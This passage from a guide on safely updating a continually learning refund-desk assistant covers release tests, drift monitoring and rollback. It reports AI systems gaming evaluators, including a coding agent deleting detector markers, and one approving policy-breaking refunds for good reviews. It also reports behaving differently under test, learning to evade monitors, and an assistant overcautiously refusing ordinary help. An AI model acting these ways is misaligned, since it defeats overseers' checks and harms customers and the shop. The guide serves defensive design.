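With a cap of 50, at least 49 customers run into the fault before the assistant learns about it, whether that takes two weeks or half a year. The shop may accept this for a confusing delivery estimate, but not for a kettle that overheats. It could use two thresholds. Three reports would alert an employee, who could approve a lesson at once if the evidence is good. Without an employee's approval, the assistant would learn only after 50 reports. The employee would hear of the rare fault after about ten days.

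Counting accounts gives little protection if the accounts aren't independent. Microsoft blamed coordinated users for Tay's behaviour, and the trick against Meta's assistant spread through public channels. Fifty people who follow the same post would be counted as fifty independent reports. The shop can require a real purchase, check each report against the order data and wait for reports from several different weeks. Each condition makes an attack harder but also further delays learning from correct reports. Customers with an unusual product or a minority dialect may never reach 50, so the assistant would learn mainly from the majority.

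The shop could use only one rating from each account in each round of training. Hillel and colleagues' attack with 100 false ratings would then need 100 accounts, but their results don't show that any smaller number of false ratings is safe.

Companies can also act against abusive accounts. According to QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), Airbnb's system recognises repeat offenders instead of judging each message alone. It also removes blocked messages from the conversation history so that they can't influence later replies. In a trial run, Airbnb found that one configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages, a common problem with stricter filters.

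### Removing personal data and adding noise

The shop can't strip out everything personal. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (2026) points out that removing sensitive values makes a memory less useful. A refund desk, for example, can't send a replacement without an address. The address can stay in the customer's own record, and the lesson shared across customers only needs to include that the lid is stiff.

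Automatic cleaning of stored entries is unreliable. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how one user's harmless habits passed to another. For example, one user told an agent that "last year" meant the past 12 months, and the agent later applied this to somebody who meant the calendar year. In tests designed to provoke such errors, they occurred in 57% to 71% of runs. Having a model rewrite each entry before storing it cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a shared chat history. In two medical databases, it cut the rate only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because entries there also contained program code and the rewriting left habits in the code. These were working habits and not personal data, but a shop should likewise clean every part of a record, including attachments and order fields.

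Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what a result can reveal about one person. Take two sets of reports, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular customer. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set of outcomes S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. If ε is small, the outcome says little about whether she took part. The shop could count the accounts behind a lesson, add random noise to the count and adopt the lesson if the result is at least 50. With one vote per account, she can change the count by at most 1, and noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. At ε = 0.5, her presence changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.65, and the noise has a standard deviation of √2/0.5 ≈ 2.8, which is small next to 50. If each account had ten votes, the noise would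 have to be ten times as large. The cap that hinders abusers therefore also makes privacy cheaper.

The guarantee covers only the decision to adopt a lesson, so someone still has to word the lesson without copying a conversation. The limits also add up across lessons. A customer who contributes to ten such lessons has a total ε of 5, which protects her very little, since e⁵ is about 148. Noise of this size would also make the alert that triggers at three reports nearly useless, so an employee looking for rare faults has to see the real reports.

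## Limits on what may change and tests before release

Vote caps and careful filing keep many bad lessons away from the refund desk's assistant, but some will still end up in a proposed update. The shop therefore has to decide which parts of the assistant an update may change, and test the permitted changes before they reach every customer.

### Sorting the changes

The amount of checking should depend on how much damage a bad update could do, which *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) calls its "blast radius". For the refund desk, the sorting could look like this:

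| What changes | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A shorter apology | Free within set bounds, with automatic tests |
| Knowledge and routing | A new help article, or a different team for warranty questions | The full release sequence below |
| Refund rules, identity checks, the right to reach a person, permissions, evaluators | A higher refund limit than $100 | Only an employee may change them |

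*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes similar tiers and recommends assigning each update to a tier before testing it. Otherwise, a good test score could be used to justify treating a risky change as a minor one.

Changes to the locked items can raise the assistant's score without helping anyone. For example, undue refunds bring good ratings, and customers who can't reach a person often leave silently, which may count as a resolution. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes a customer-service agent that began approving refunds against company policy after one such refund earned a glowing public review. The article doesn't name the company or a source, so the story is an illustration, not evidence, though it closely resembles the collapse in Shao and colleagues' simulation.

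Evaluators belong on the list of locked items because an AI can interfere with them, as the coding agent did when it removed the markers its detector relied on. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots and other agents with bodies, recommends that whatever proposes an update should not be the only thing that evaluates it. The assistant can still report problems with a locked item. If many customers dispute how it counts the 30 days, it can send the cases to an employee, who decides whether to clarify the rule.

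Limits should also cover the AI's writing style, because changing it can affect the quality of answers. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep final replies to 100 words or fewer. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days and said it had done harm in combination with other prompt changes. Testing each line of a prompt separately could miss such combined effects.

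Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes a similar problem in customer service. The company's support assistant had recommended a competitor's product, so staff told it not to discuss competitors. It then refused to help a customer connect Microsoft Teams. Staff replaced the ban with an instruction to "act in the best interest of Salesforce". This instruction is more flexible but vaguer, and a similar one could lead an assistant that handles refunds to refuse valid claims. The bounds on wording should therefore be specific: a maximum length, facts that every reply must include, promises that are not allowed in any reply, and a pass on the paired tone test.

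### Enforcing the limits outside the model

If the locked rules exist only in the assistant's instructions, the model may not follow them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often this happens on tau2-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks described earlier. The assistant ran on a model with 26 billion weights and had the airline's policy in its instructions, but 66.3% of its tool calls that changed a booking or another record broke the policy. That rate partly reflects a strict reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes, but it was still 36.8% under a looser reading.

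NOMOS uses a language model to translate the written policy into rules before the assistant goes into service. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the rules in microseconds. The checks rely on tool results and the customer's messages, not on the model's own output about what has happened. With these checks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks and to 2.6% in the airline tasks, and the assistant completed at least as many tasks as before.

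Badly made rules can also shut down a service. One policy clause required the assistant to authenticate customers before any action. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication was complete, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have got past the start. NOMOS repairs or rejects faulty rules automatically, and only 10 of 79 candidate airline rules reached the gate. Replaying rules over old transcripts showed that one rule, in the domain used for development, would have blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in tasks the assistant had completed correctly. A shop should likewise test its payment rules on a few hundred past valid claims before switching them on.

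The gate checks only tool calls, so the shop needs separate tests for false promises. It should also test that its software actually enforces its limits. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), from the team behind the personal health assistant Kicker, describes a request to save a draft email that was made with read-only permission. The team's own software passed the request on, and only the simulated mail provider refused it.

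Salesforce has moved some tasks from the model to fixed rules. Holmes and McLaughlin's *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* reports that the company has told customers its agent sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. At Vivint, the agent failed to send satisfaction surveys consistently until Salesforce introduced a fixed trigger, according to Windows Report's *Salesforce Moves Away From LLM Use Over Enterprise AI Reliability Concerns*. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* reports that a spokesperson denied Salesforce was backtracking on the models.

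### One update from proposal to release

The customer with the kettle wrote on 8 April to ask where her $60 refund was. Suppose that after forty similar conversations, an AI agent proposes a new instruction: "If a refund hasn't arrived, give the date we sent it and the date by which the bank should credit it. Don't offer to transfer the customer to a person before then."

A sentence that adds knowledge to the assistant's instructions may go forward, but an employee deletes any sentence that restricts customers' access to a person. Software can protect the file that contains the rules for handing customers over to a person, but a sentence about handovers could appear in any instruction. The button for reaching a person must therefore work whatever the instructions contain, and the tests should count how often the assistant offers a handover.

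**Quarantine.** The shop saves the remaining sentence as a numbered version that the live assistant can't load. Nobody edits this version during testing, because the results apply only to the text tested. Lonkar points out that anyone who revises an update after seeing its results needs new test cases, because the old ones influenced the revision.

**Regression tests.** These check whether the update has broken anything that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, show why success on past failures isn't enough. If Z is the share of conversations that the current version gets wrong, then in simplified form

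overall gain = Z × (gain on past failures) − (1 − Z) × (loss on past successes).

If an assistant fails in 10% of conversations and an update fixes 30% of those, its overall success rate rises by 3 percentage points. A drop of just over 3.3 points in the success rate on the other 90% would cancel that gain. If the assistant both learns from complaints and is tested on them, the tests won't detect the drop. Cai and colleagues also prove that smaller gains can take more evaluation to confirm, so safely improving an assistant that already works well can require more testing.

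*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends building the regression set from past incidents. The shop should also keep a second set that the proposing agent never sees, as Airbnb does with the "holdout" data mentioned in the QCon San Francisco abstract. In this example, one old case involves a customer whose bank rejected her refund. The current version passes her to staff, but the updated one tells her to wait for money that isn't coming. The agent adds "first check that the payment went through", and testing of the revised version starts again with new cases.

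**Adversarial cases.** The tester plays customers who try to exploit the change, for instance by claiming that the bank's date has passed and demanding a second payment. The Kicker team tested two deliberately risky edits to an assistant's instructions this way, including one that encouraged it to accept reasonable offers on the owner's behalf. The test emails tried to extract private details or unauthorised commitments. *Safe Personal RSI* blocks an update after a confirmed leak in certain severe cases, even if a later repair fixes the leak, and keeps the current instructions if no version passes.

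Across three models, the procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt the edits, 12 for safety and 8 because the assistant became less useful. Without the tests, one edit would have raised Qwen3-14B's violations from 21 in 140 attacks to 39, and the other would have raised them to 55. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the same edits caused at most one violation each, so a shop that switches models can't rely on earlier test results. In a separate trial, a repair written by a language model removed all the violations on GPT-5.6 Luna, but so did a general rule written by hand. The tests used invented email accounts and edits chosen to cause trouble, so the rejection rate doesn't show how often the procedure would reject ordinary updates to a service assistant.

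In a **silent run**, the update receives copies of real messages and drafts replies that no customer sees, while the live version answers the customers. The update's tools can look up orders but can't make payments. Employees compare the two versions' replies wherever they differ. This tests the update on real customers' language, which user simulators can't fully reproduce, without exposing customers to its mistakes. But the comparison is fair only for the first reply, because the customer's next message responds to the live version, and the update is then continuing a conversation it didn't conduct.

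**Staged release.** The shop releases the update to perhaps 1% of customers, then 10%, then half, as long as the results stay good. It should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to a version, so that someone who writes twice doesn't get two different answers. Lonkar adds that the shop must decide beforehand when to stop the trial and who can stop it, and that the update must not keep learning during the trial. Otherwise, customers would be testing a version that had never passed the earlier stages. For changes that affect payments, Lonkar considers a silent run or approval of each action more suitable than live use.

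**Approval.** An employee approves the move from the silent run to the first customers and, later, the release to everyone. Cursor's pre-release checks fit into a five-hour cycle, but this sequence would take a refund desk days or weeks, mostly to collect enough conversations.

### What a small sample can show

Salesforce planned a four-week rollout when it put its support assistant on its own help site in fall 2024. Only 10% of logged-in users had access in the first week. They had fewer than 150 conversations with the assistant, which the team reviewed by hand.

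That works well for common faults. The early conversations showed, for example, that when customers asked about their "live chat", the assistant thought they wanted to talk to a person. A fault in 5% of conversations is almost certain to appear at least once in 150 (1 − 0.95¹⁵⁰ ≈ 99.95%), but one that occurs once in a thousand conversations has only a 14% chance.

If the team had found no wrongful actions in 150 conversations, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2%. The usual shortcut for this upper limit, at 95% confidence, is to divide 3 by the number of tests when none has failed. Even after 3,000 tests without a failure, the rate could be about 0.1%, or 100 failures a year at a shop with 100,000 conversations a year.

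Comparing two versions takes far more data. Suppose the baseline version wrongly refunds 1% of customers and the shop wants to notice if an update raises this to 1.5%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, the number of conversations needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985] / 0.005² ≈ 7,700.

At 150 conversations a week, the new version alone would need almost a year to collect enough conversations. Ten months after the launch, Salesforce's assistant was handling 45,000 a week. At that volume, an equal split would take two and a half days. Giving the update to only 10% of customers would take a little over a week, because the larger comparison group partly makes up for the smaller test group. A shop with 500 conversations a week would need about seven months even with an equal split. It can't detect this kind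 of harm by staged release, so it depends on regression tests and the payment software.

The calculation also assumes that somebody knows which refunds were wrongful, which for damaged goods takes an employee's judgement.

Salesforce was cautious at first, but a few weeks after the launch, when mistakes had become rare, chief executive Marc Benioff told the team it was being too conservative. The company then moved to what it calls rapid iteration and real-time learning. It reports a resolution rate of around 85%, but a serious fault affecting one customer in a thousand might not show up in that figure. However, its assistant mostly answered questions at that stage, and a wrong answer is usually easier to correct than a wrong payment.

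### Testing many updates

A learning loop produces many updates, and some useless ones will pass testing by luck. If a test wrongly approves 5% of useless updates and the shop tries 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Many systems don't use a 5% test and keep any change that scores higher. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small Qwen models while another model repeatedly edited their instructions, scoring each edit on the same 40 mathematics problems. In runs where no large improvement was available, the rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help on new problems. The smallest model lost about five percentage points of accuracy.

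PACE replaces the rule with a betting test. Both versions answer the same questions, and the test ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the new version is right (a win), and halves it when only the old one is right (a loss). The update passes if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6) or ten wins with one loss. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can check after every question and stop early. In the same runs, PACE adopted fewer than one edit on average, and when ZayxShawn planted a real improvement, PACE kept it.

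The 5% limit still applies to each update separately, so over a year some useless updates could get through. Lonkar limits the total error by allowing each successive test a smaller share of it. In a simple version with 5% overall, the first update gets 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, which makes later updates very hard to approve. ZayxShawn tried another method that tightens the standard over time, which sometimes rejected the one edit that helped. A shop could reasonably use the PACE rule for wording and Lonkar's stricter limit for knowledge and routing, where a false approval does more harm.

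### Comparing every update with the baseline version

An update can also pass despite being slightly worse than the previous version, because every test has to allow for a small loss. Suppose the shop accepts a rise of 0.1 percentage points in wrongful refunds with each update. If fifty updates each raise the rate by that much, it goes from 1% to 6%.

No single update would have raised an alarm, because detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 conversations per version. Detecting a rise from 1% to 6% takes only about 210 per version, so the shop can catch the decline with relatively few conversations if it compares each update with the baseline version as well as with the current one.

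In Lonkar's framework, an update must beat the current version on at least one main goal. It must also keep protected qualities, such as the rate of correct refusals, within a set distance of a fixed reference. If that distance is 0.5 points and the tests are accurate, the total loss stays within 0.5 points no matter how many updates follow.

Eventually the baseline becomes outdated. Lonkar requires a separate test of each new baseline against the previous one. Each test permits a small loss, and these losses can add up. Three replacements with a tolerance of 0.2 points each, plus the 0.5 points for the current update, permit a total loss of 1.1 points from the original. This sum is valid only while the test and the mix of customers stay the same. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the right answer to many old cases changes, and the new baseline needs a full evaluation.

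### Exploring within a loss limit

During a staged release, the shop must also decide how many customers should get an unproven version. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives a rule for this. A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a series of choices between options with unknown rewards. The paper's example is a fictional company that wants to try new content on its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time.

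The total reward must satisfy

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀

after every conversation t, where μ₀ is the baseline version's average reward and α is the share that the company is willing to lose. The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the budget for exploration.

Suppose the baseline version resolves 70% of conversations (μ₀ = 0.7) and α is 0.1. Each conversation with the baseline version then adds 0.07 to the budget on average. An untried version might resolve nothing, in which case one conversation with it subtracts 0.63, so nine baseline conversations are needed to offset one trial. Once the data show that the new version resolves at least 50%, a trial subtracts no more than 0.13, which about two baseline conversations offset. Once they show that it resolves more than 63%, trials no longer reduce the budget.

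The algorithm picks the version with the best optimistic estimate. It then uses a pessimistic estimate to check whether that version could push the budget below zero. If so, it uses the baseline version instead. This learns faster than building up a large reserve before trying anything new. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to cases where the best choice depends on the customer.

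Falling back on the baseline version doesn't always repair the damage. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when one action affects the next situation, an experiment can lead to a state from which even the baseline policy performs badly. For example, a customer who has received a false promise may stay angry even after the baseline version takes over. The limit also applies to the total, so the whole 10% loss could fall on customers who write in a minority dialect.

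The rule limits losses only in what the company chose to measure, so it offers no protection if the reward is wrong. If the baseline version averages 4.0 stars and a version that refunds anyone who argues averages 4.5, every undue refund adds to the exploration budget. Nothing triggers a return to the baseline, and the algorithm gradually gives the generous version to more customers.

Release tests have the same weakness, as Lonkar showed in a simulation without real agents. Each of 3,000 campaigns proposed ten updates, and each update had an even chance of being harmful, meaning 0.10 worse than the current version. When the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, a test that relied on the evaluator's scores approved harmful updates in 2,997 campaigns. The other three match the number expected to have no harmful updates by chance (3,000/2¹⁰ ≈ 2.9). Even 80,000 samples per update didn't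 help, because more data only gave a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

Before judging updates, a second test estimated the evaluator's error by comparing the evaluator with a trusted procedure. It approved no harmful updates. But with 5,000 comparisons per measure for each update, it approved only 53% to 76% of the good ones, and it needed 20,000 to approve them all. Few shops could have employees check that many conversations. This is another reason to keep refund rules out of the learning loop, since software can verify them directly.

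### When people approve without reading

An employee may notice that an update makes no sense even though it scores well. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was wrong with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But people who approve many requests tend to stop examining them.

The clearest numbers come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the actions Claude Code asks permission for. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% stopped it. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap between the testers and the automated check is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic published these figures to justify asking users less often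 and the testers had no project of their own to lose.

Habit also seems to develop over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, while they wrote 22% fewer comments per review. In the same projects, approval of code written by humans fell. The agents may have improved in the meantime, which would justify some of the extra trust, but the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also had the sharpest drop in comments.

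Constant approval requests can also lead people to switch the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging or mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 reports, some of which were also among the 80, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do.

Giving people better information reduces unsafe approvals, but it can also slow them down and lead them to reject more legitimate actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions. Some requests looked harmless but broke a rule in combination with earlier steps, such as sending an approved auditor a file built from data that the user had wanted to keep private. When the screen showed only the request, people approved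 55.0% of the unsafe actions. When it also restated the user's rule and explained the combined effect, they approved 24.2%. They also approved fewer legitimate actions, 85.8% instead of 91.7%, and took 33 seconds instead of 16. With a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5% of the unsafe actions, and the difference between the log and the explanation could be due to chance.

If these rates held at a refund desk with 100 proposed updates, five of them harmful, the bare request would let through about three harmful updates and block eight good ones. The fuller screen would let through about one and block 13 or 14. Employees reviewing updates would have more time than the volunteers did, and probably know more about the shop, so actual results could be better.

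This suggests asking people rarely and about larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of whole plans but only 3% of individual actions, although many rejected plans may have been unwanted rather than unsafe. The refund desk can let automatic tests decide on wording changes and send other updates to an employee only after they pass every earlier stage. The request should state the effect on customers, which an employee can judge much faster than a page of edited instructions. For example, it could read, "In 200 past chats, this version offered to connect the customer to a person 31 times, and the current one did so 44 times."

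Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. The shop could also borrow from Anthropic's experiment by putting a harmful update into the queue every month, with software blocking its release. If employees keep approving these updates, the shop shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

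## Monitoring, rollback and repair

The refund desk's assistant still needs monitoring after an update has passed its tests and reached every customer, because the assistant keeps learning and the test results are soon out of date.

### Why a test result expires

In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez uses a hypothetical coding assistant to illustrate the problem. Its weights change whenever a programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to refusals ("I'm a security professional"), and many of them are telling the truth. The assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies a legitimate user, so over thousands of conversations it refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it.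 It may also learn to recognise the style of a test and behave more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use.

In the same way, ordinary pushback could gradually make a refund desk less likely to refuse refunds, since many customers who dispute a refusal are right, like the customer with the kettle.

A model card, in which a developer sets out a model's abilities and limits, soon goes out of date as the assistant keeps learning. If the assistant then causes harm, investigators have to work out whether the original training, the later learning or both were responsible.

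The essay's argument covers changes to weights but not memory, on the grounds that a company can delete a bad document. That distinction is hard to defend after the experiments on remembered conversations, in which models with frozen weights became much less safe. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, counts stored memory as a form of continual learning. It adds that monitors, like tests, become outdated as the system changes. A filter tuned on the released version may block requests the system has since learned to handle and miss faults it has since developed.

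*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* attributes the same problem to safety work no longer coming last, and lists other protections that depended on that order. Developers remove dangerous material from training data, but an agent that learns in service can pick it up from users piece by piece. A monitor loses its value if the agent learns from its verdicts, because that amounts to training the agent to evade it. The post suggests repeating some character training before each redeployment, so that safety work comes last again. For refunds, the eligibility check in the payment software always comes last because it runs after the model.

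Test results can stop being valid even if the shop changes nothing. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day. The researchers suspected a silent change by the provider, though one failure could also be chance. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) gives stronger evidence. The same experiment, with the same version of GPT-4o listed as the evaluator, showed a clear effect in all eight runs in May and in none of the eight runs in June. So a shop that uses a model to judge its assistant needs to recheck the judge on old transcripts. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes validation again. A refund desk could do this only if staff can take over the chats.

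Barez's essay proposes four remedies:

- Drift bounds keep the system within a measurable distance of the tested version and trigger a new evaluation if it strays too far.
- Update logs record what it learned in service.
- Separation keeps the parts that hold safety behaviour stable while other parts learn.
- Continuous certification replaces one-off approval with monitoring that regulators can follow in real time.

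The essay acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. Separation is the easiest for a refund desk because the payment rules are already outside the model. It is much harder inside the weights because, according to the essay, nothing divides those that hold safety training from the rest. Drift bounds require a way to measure drift.

### Hidden test conversations

Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally test a system after every step of learning, but consider this infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt to each user. It may be feasible for a refund desk, which has a narrower job, depending on how often the assistant is updated. If a shop handles 2,000 conversations a week and runs 200 test conversations on each new version, weekly updates add about a tenth to the load. Updating every five hours would require 6,720 test conversations a week, more than three for every real one.

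The tests should run on a copy of the assistant that includes the live memory, since an empty memory would hide any changes the notes have caused. The copy can't make payments or save anything. Its transcripts and scores must stay out of the learning loop, because models may overfit to evaluations they meet repeatedly, as Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* Replacing some of the test conversations every few months also helps, as long as the old and new sets are run side by side once.

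The test set has to cover more than the behaviour each update is meant to change. *Thomson* (2026) points out that forgetting can be detected only by comparison with a baseline, and may affect abilities that tests of the new skill don't cover. For the refund desk, that means testing identity checks, failed payments, handovers and privacy even when the update is about delivery dates.

Each of these topics also needs its own score. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise, but the model's willingness to turn down extra resources or power dropped by about 18 points.

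Chan also suggests tests that remain valid when the refund policy changes. They need no stored answer because they check only whether an irrelevant change alters the decision. For example, a self-driving car should obey the traffic laws both by day and by night, even if those laws change from year to year. Submitting the same claim in three tones is a test of this kind. Chan notes that nobody has yet tried such tests on continually learning models.

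### Measuring drift

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define drift as the share of identical requests for which two versions choose a different outcome:

D = cases with a different outcome / all cases

They compare each version with the one before it. The shop should also compare it with the baseline version, as in the release tests. Suppose the 200 hidden conversations give these results:

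| Baseline version | New version pays | New version refuses | New version hands over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | 86 | 2 | 2 | 90 |
| Refuses | 9 | 68 | 3 | 80 |
| Hands over | 5 | 1 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | 29 | 200 |

The versions differ in 2 + 2 + 9 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 22 cases, so D = 22/200 = 11%. Much of this difference doesn't show in the totals. Handovers fall only from 30 to 29, but six customers who used to reach a person no longer do, and five others now do.

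Some of the 11% is noise. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that two OpenAI models gave different answers in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when asked the same thing again. The shop can measure this noise by running the baseline version repeatedly on the same cases. If 4% of answers change between runs, the standard error for 200 cases is √(0.04 × 0.96/200) ≈ 1.4 points. An alarm set three standard errors above 4% goes off at 17 changed cases, so 22 cases (11%) would trigger it.

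In Kaplan's experiments, a test of 30 questions per behaviour, each in six wordings, could reliably detect shifts of about 3 to 11 points, depending on the model. Most of the noise came from the tested model's randomness and little from the judge, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

As Abbas and colleagues stress, D doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so an employee has to read the 22 cases. The update is harmful if the nine new payments all went to customers with invalid claims, but it is the improvement the shop wanted if the baseline version had been miscounting the 30 days. D also misses changes within an outcome, such as a correct refusal that now comes with a false reason, so the tests need a separate score for facts and promises.

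### Live rates and the alarm rule

Hidden tests cover only what somebody thought to include, so the shop should also track weekly rates of refunds, handovers, repeat contacts and complaints, both for all customers and for each group. Abbas and colleagues argue that limits on failures should hold within every affected group, not only on average.

Suppose 8% of the shop's 2,000 weekly conversations normally end in a refund. Chance alone moves that rate by about 0.6 points from week to week. If an update raises it to 8.6%, an alarm that waits for a single week three standard deviations above normal takes about 44 weeks on average. A cumulative sum is much faster:

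S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

Here z is how many standard deviations the week's rate is above normal, and the alarm sounds when S reaches 5. If the refund rate stays one standard deviation too high, S grows by about 0.5 a week and reaches 5 after roughly ten weeks. A second sum is used to detect falls. For a group with 100 conversations a week, the standard deviation is 2.7 percentage points, so in the same ten weeks the method detects a rise to 10.7% but not one to 8.6%. Tracking four rates in five groups would produce about two false alarms a year.

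Refunds can rise because of a faulty update to the AI or a bad batch of kettles. To tell which, the shop can keep perhaps 5% of customers on the baseline version. Faulty kettles raise the refund rate in both groups, but a faulty update raises it only among customers using the updated version.

It also has to decide in advance what an alarm leads to. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by the US standards agency NIST, found that practitioners lacked trusted guidelines for monitoring, and one workshop participant said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor finds an anomaly. A rule for the refund desk could be:

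| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A forbidden payment or promise in a hidden test, repeated on a second run | Roll back at once |
| 17 or more changed outcomes out of 200 | Pause learning until an employee has read them |
| A live rate's sum reaches 5 | Pause learning and compare with the 5% |
| The provider changes the model | Pause learning and run the full evaluation |

Pausing learning causes little disruption, because the assistant keeps serving customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend such "circuit-breakers" and also propose forecasting problems. An evaluator would let copies of a system learn from long simulated histories, test them at intervals, and train a model to predict how the live system will change. This proposal has no results for commercial assistants. The main obstacle, which the researchers acknowledge, is that two nearly identical systems may develop very differently.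 Simulated runs can therefore prove that a danger exists, but can't rule it out, however many go well. Such a forecast could miss a sudden change like the collapse at round 60 in the memory simulation.

### What rollback restores

Suppose update 47 adds "If the customer says the item arrived broken, don't ask for a photo". The alarm sounds after 54 hours and about 640 conversations, and the shop goes back to version 46.

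A rollback restores the instructions, the workflow, the shared notes and any model weights the business has saved, as long as the restored versions were used together. It can't bring back a rented model that the provider has replaced. Customer records need to be handled separately, because rolling them back would erase every address corrected since the earlier version.

Much of the damage lies outside the assistant:

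| What remains | Repair |
|---|---|
| Refunds paid without a photo | Employees review them and decide which to accept as a loss |
| Promises not yet kept | A person honours or corrects each one |
| Notes and ratings from the 54 hours | Quarantine them, and keep them out of training |
| Lessons copied into help articles, other assistants or simulators | Trace the copies and remove them there too |
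| Customers who received wrong information | Rerun their cases on version 46 and write to those affected |

The last row is the easiest to neglect, because customers who believe a wrongful refusal see no reason to complain. Abbas and colleagues warn that a company that counts only its own losses will miss the harm to users.

Software can help correct copies of a lesson inside the system. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps a version history for every skill (a stored procedure) and can restore an earlier version across all the devices that use it. The system can't correct a lesson that someone has pasted into a help article.

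It is safer to roll back update 47 and then send a corrected update through the full release tests than to leave it in place and rely on the learning loop, which may not fix it. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes agents that revised their skills after failed desktop tasks. In the image editor GIMP, the system sometimes accepted one revision after another and still failed the task that had prompted them.

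### Tracing a decision to an update

Participants in NIST's workshops also asked, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" The refund desk can backtrack if it keeps two linked records.

| Record of each decision | Record of each update |
|---|---|
| Conversation number and time | Update number and the version it changed |
| Versions of the model, instructions and workflow | Exact text added and removed, or the saved weights |
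| Notes retrieved | Conversations and earlier notes it came from |
| Order data and policy version used | Who or what proposed it |
| Outcome, amount and any promise | Test results, with the evaluator's version |
| Result of the payment check | Who approved it, when it went live and for whom |

If an employee finds a wrongful refund, the decision record shows which version and which notes produced it. When the cause isn't obvious, the shop can rerun the conversation on stored versions. Suppose version 40 handled such cases correctly, version 56 doesn't, and one of the sixteen updates in between caused the fault. Testing version 48 halves the search, and four such steps identify the update. Because the assistant's answers vary, each step needs several runs. If the fault appears in 60% of runs with the bad update and 5% without it, the shop can run each version ten times and count it as faulty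 if the fault appears at least three times. Each step then gives the wrong answer about 1% of the time. If two updates are harmful only in combination, the search finds only the later one.

*EASE* (2026) uses a similar comparison to measure the effect of single edits, running agents on the same tasks with an edit and with it undone. It tested each sampled edit on four tasks, which is enough to estimate the average effect of many edits but not to judge any one of them.

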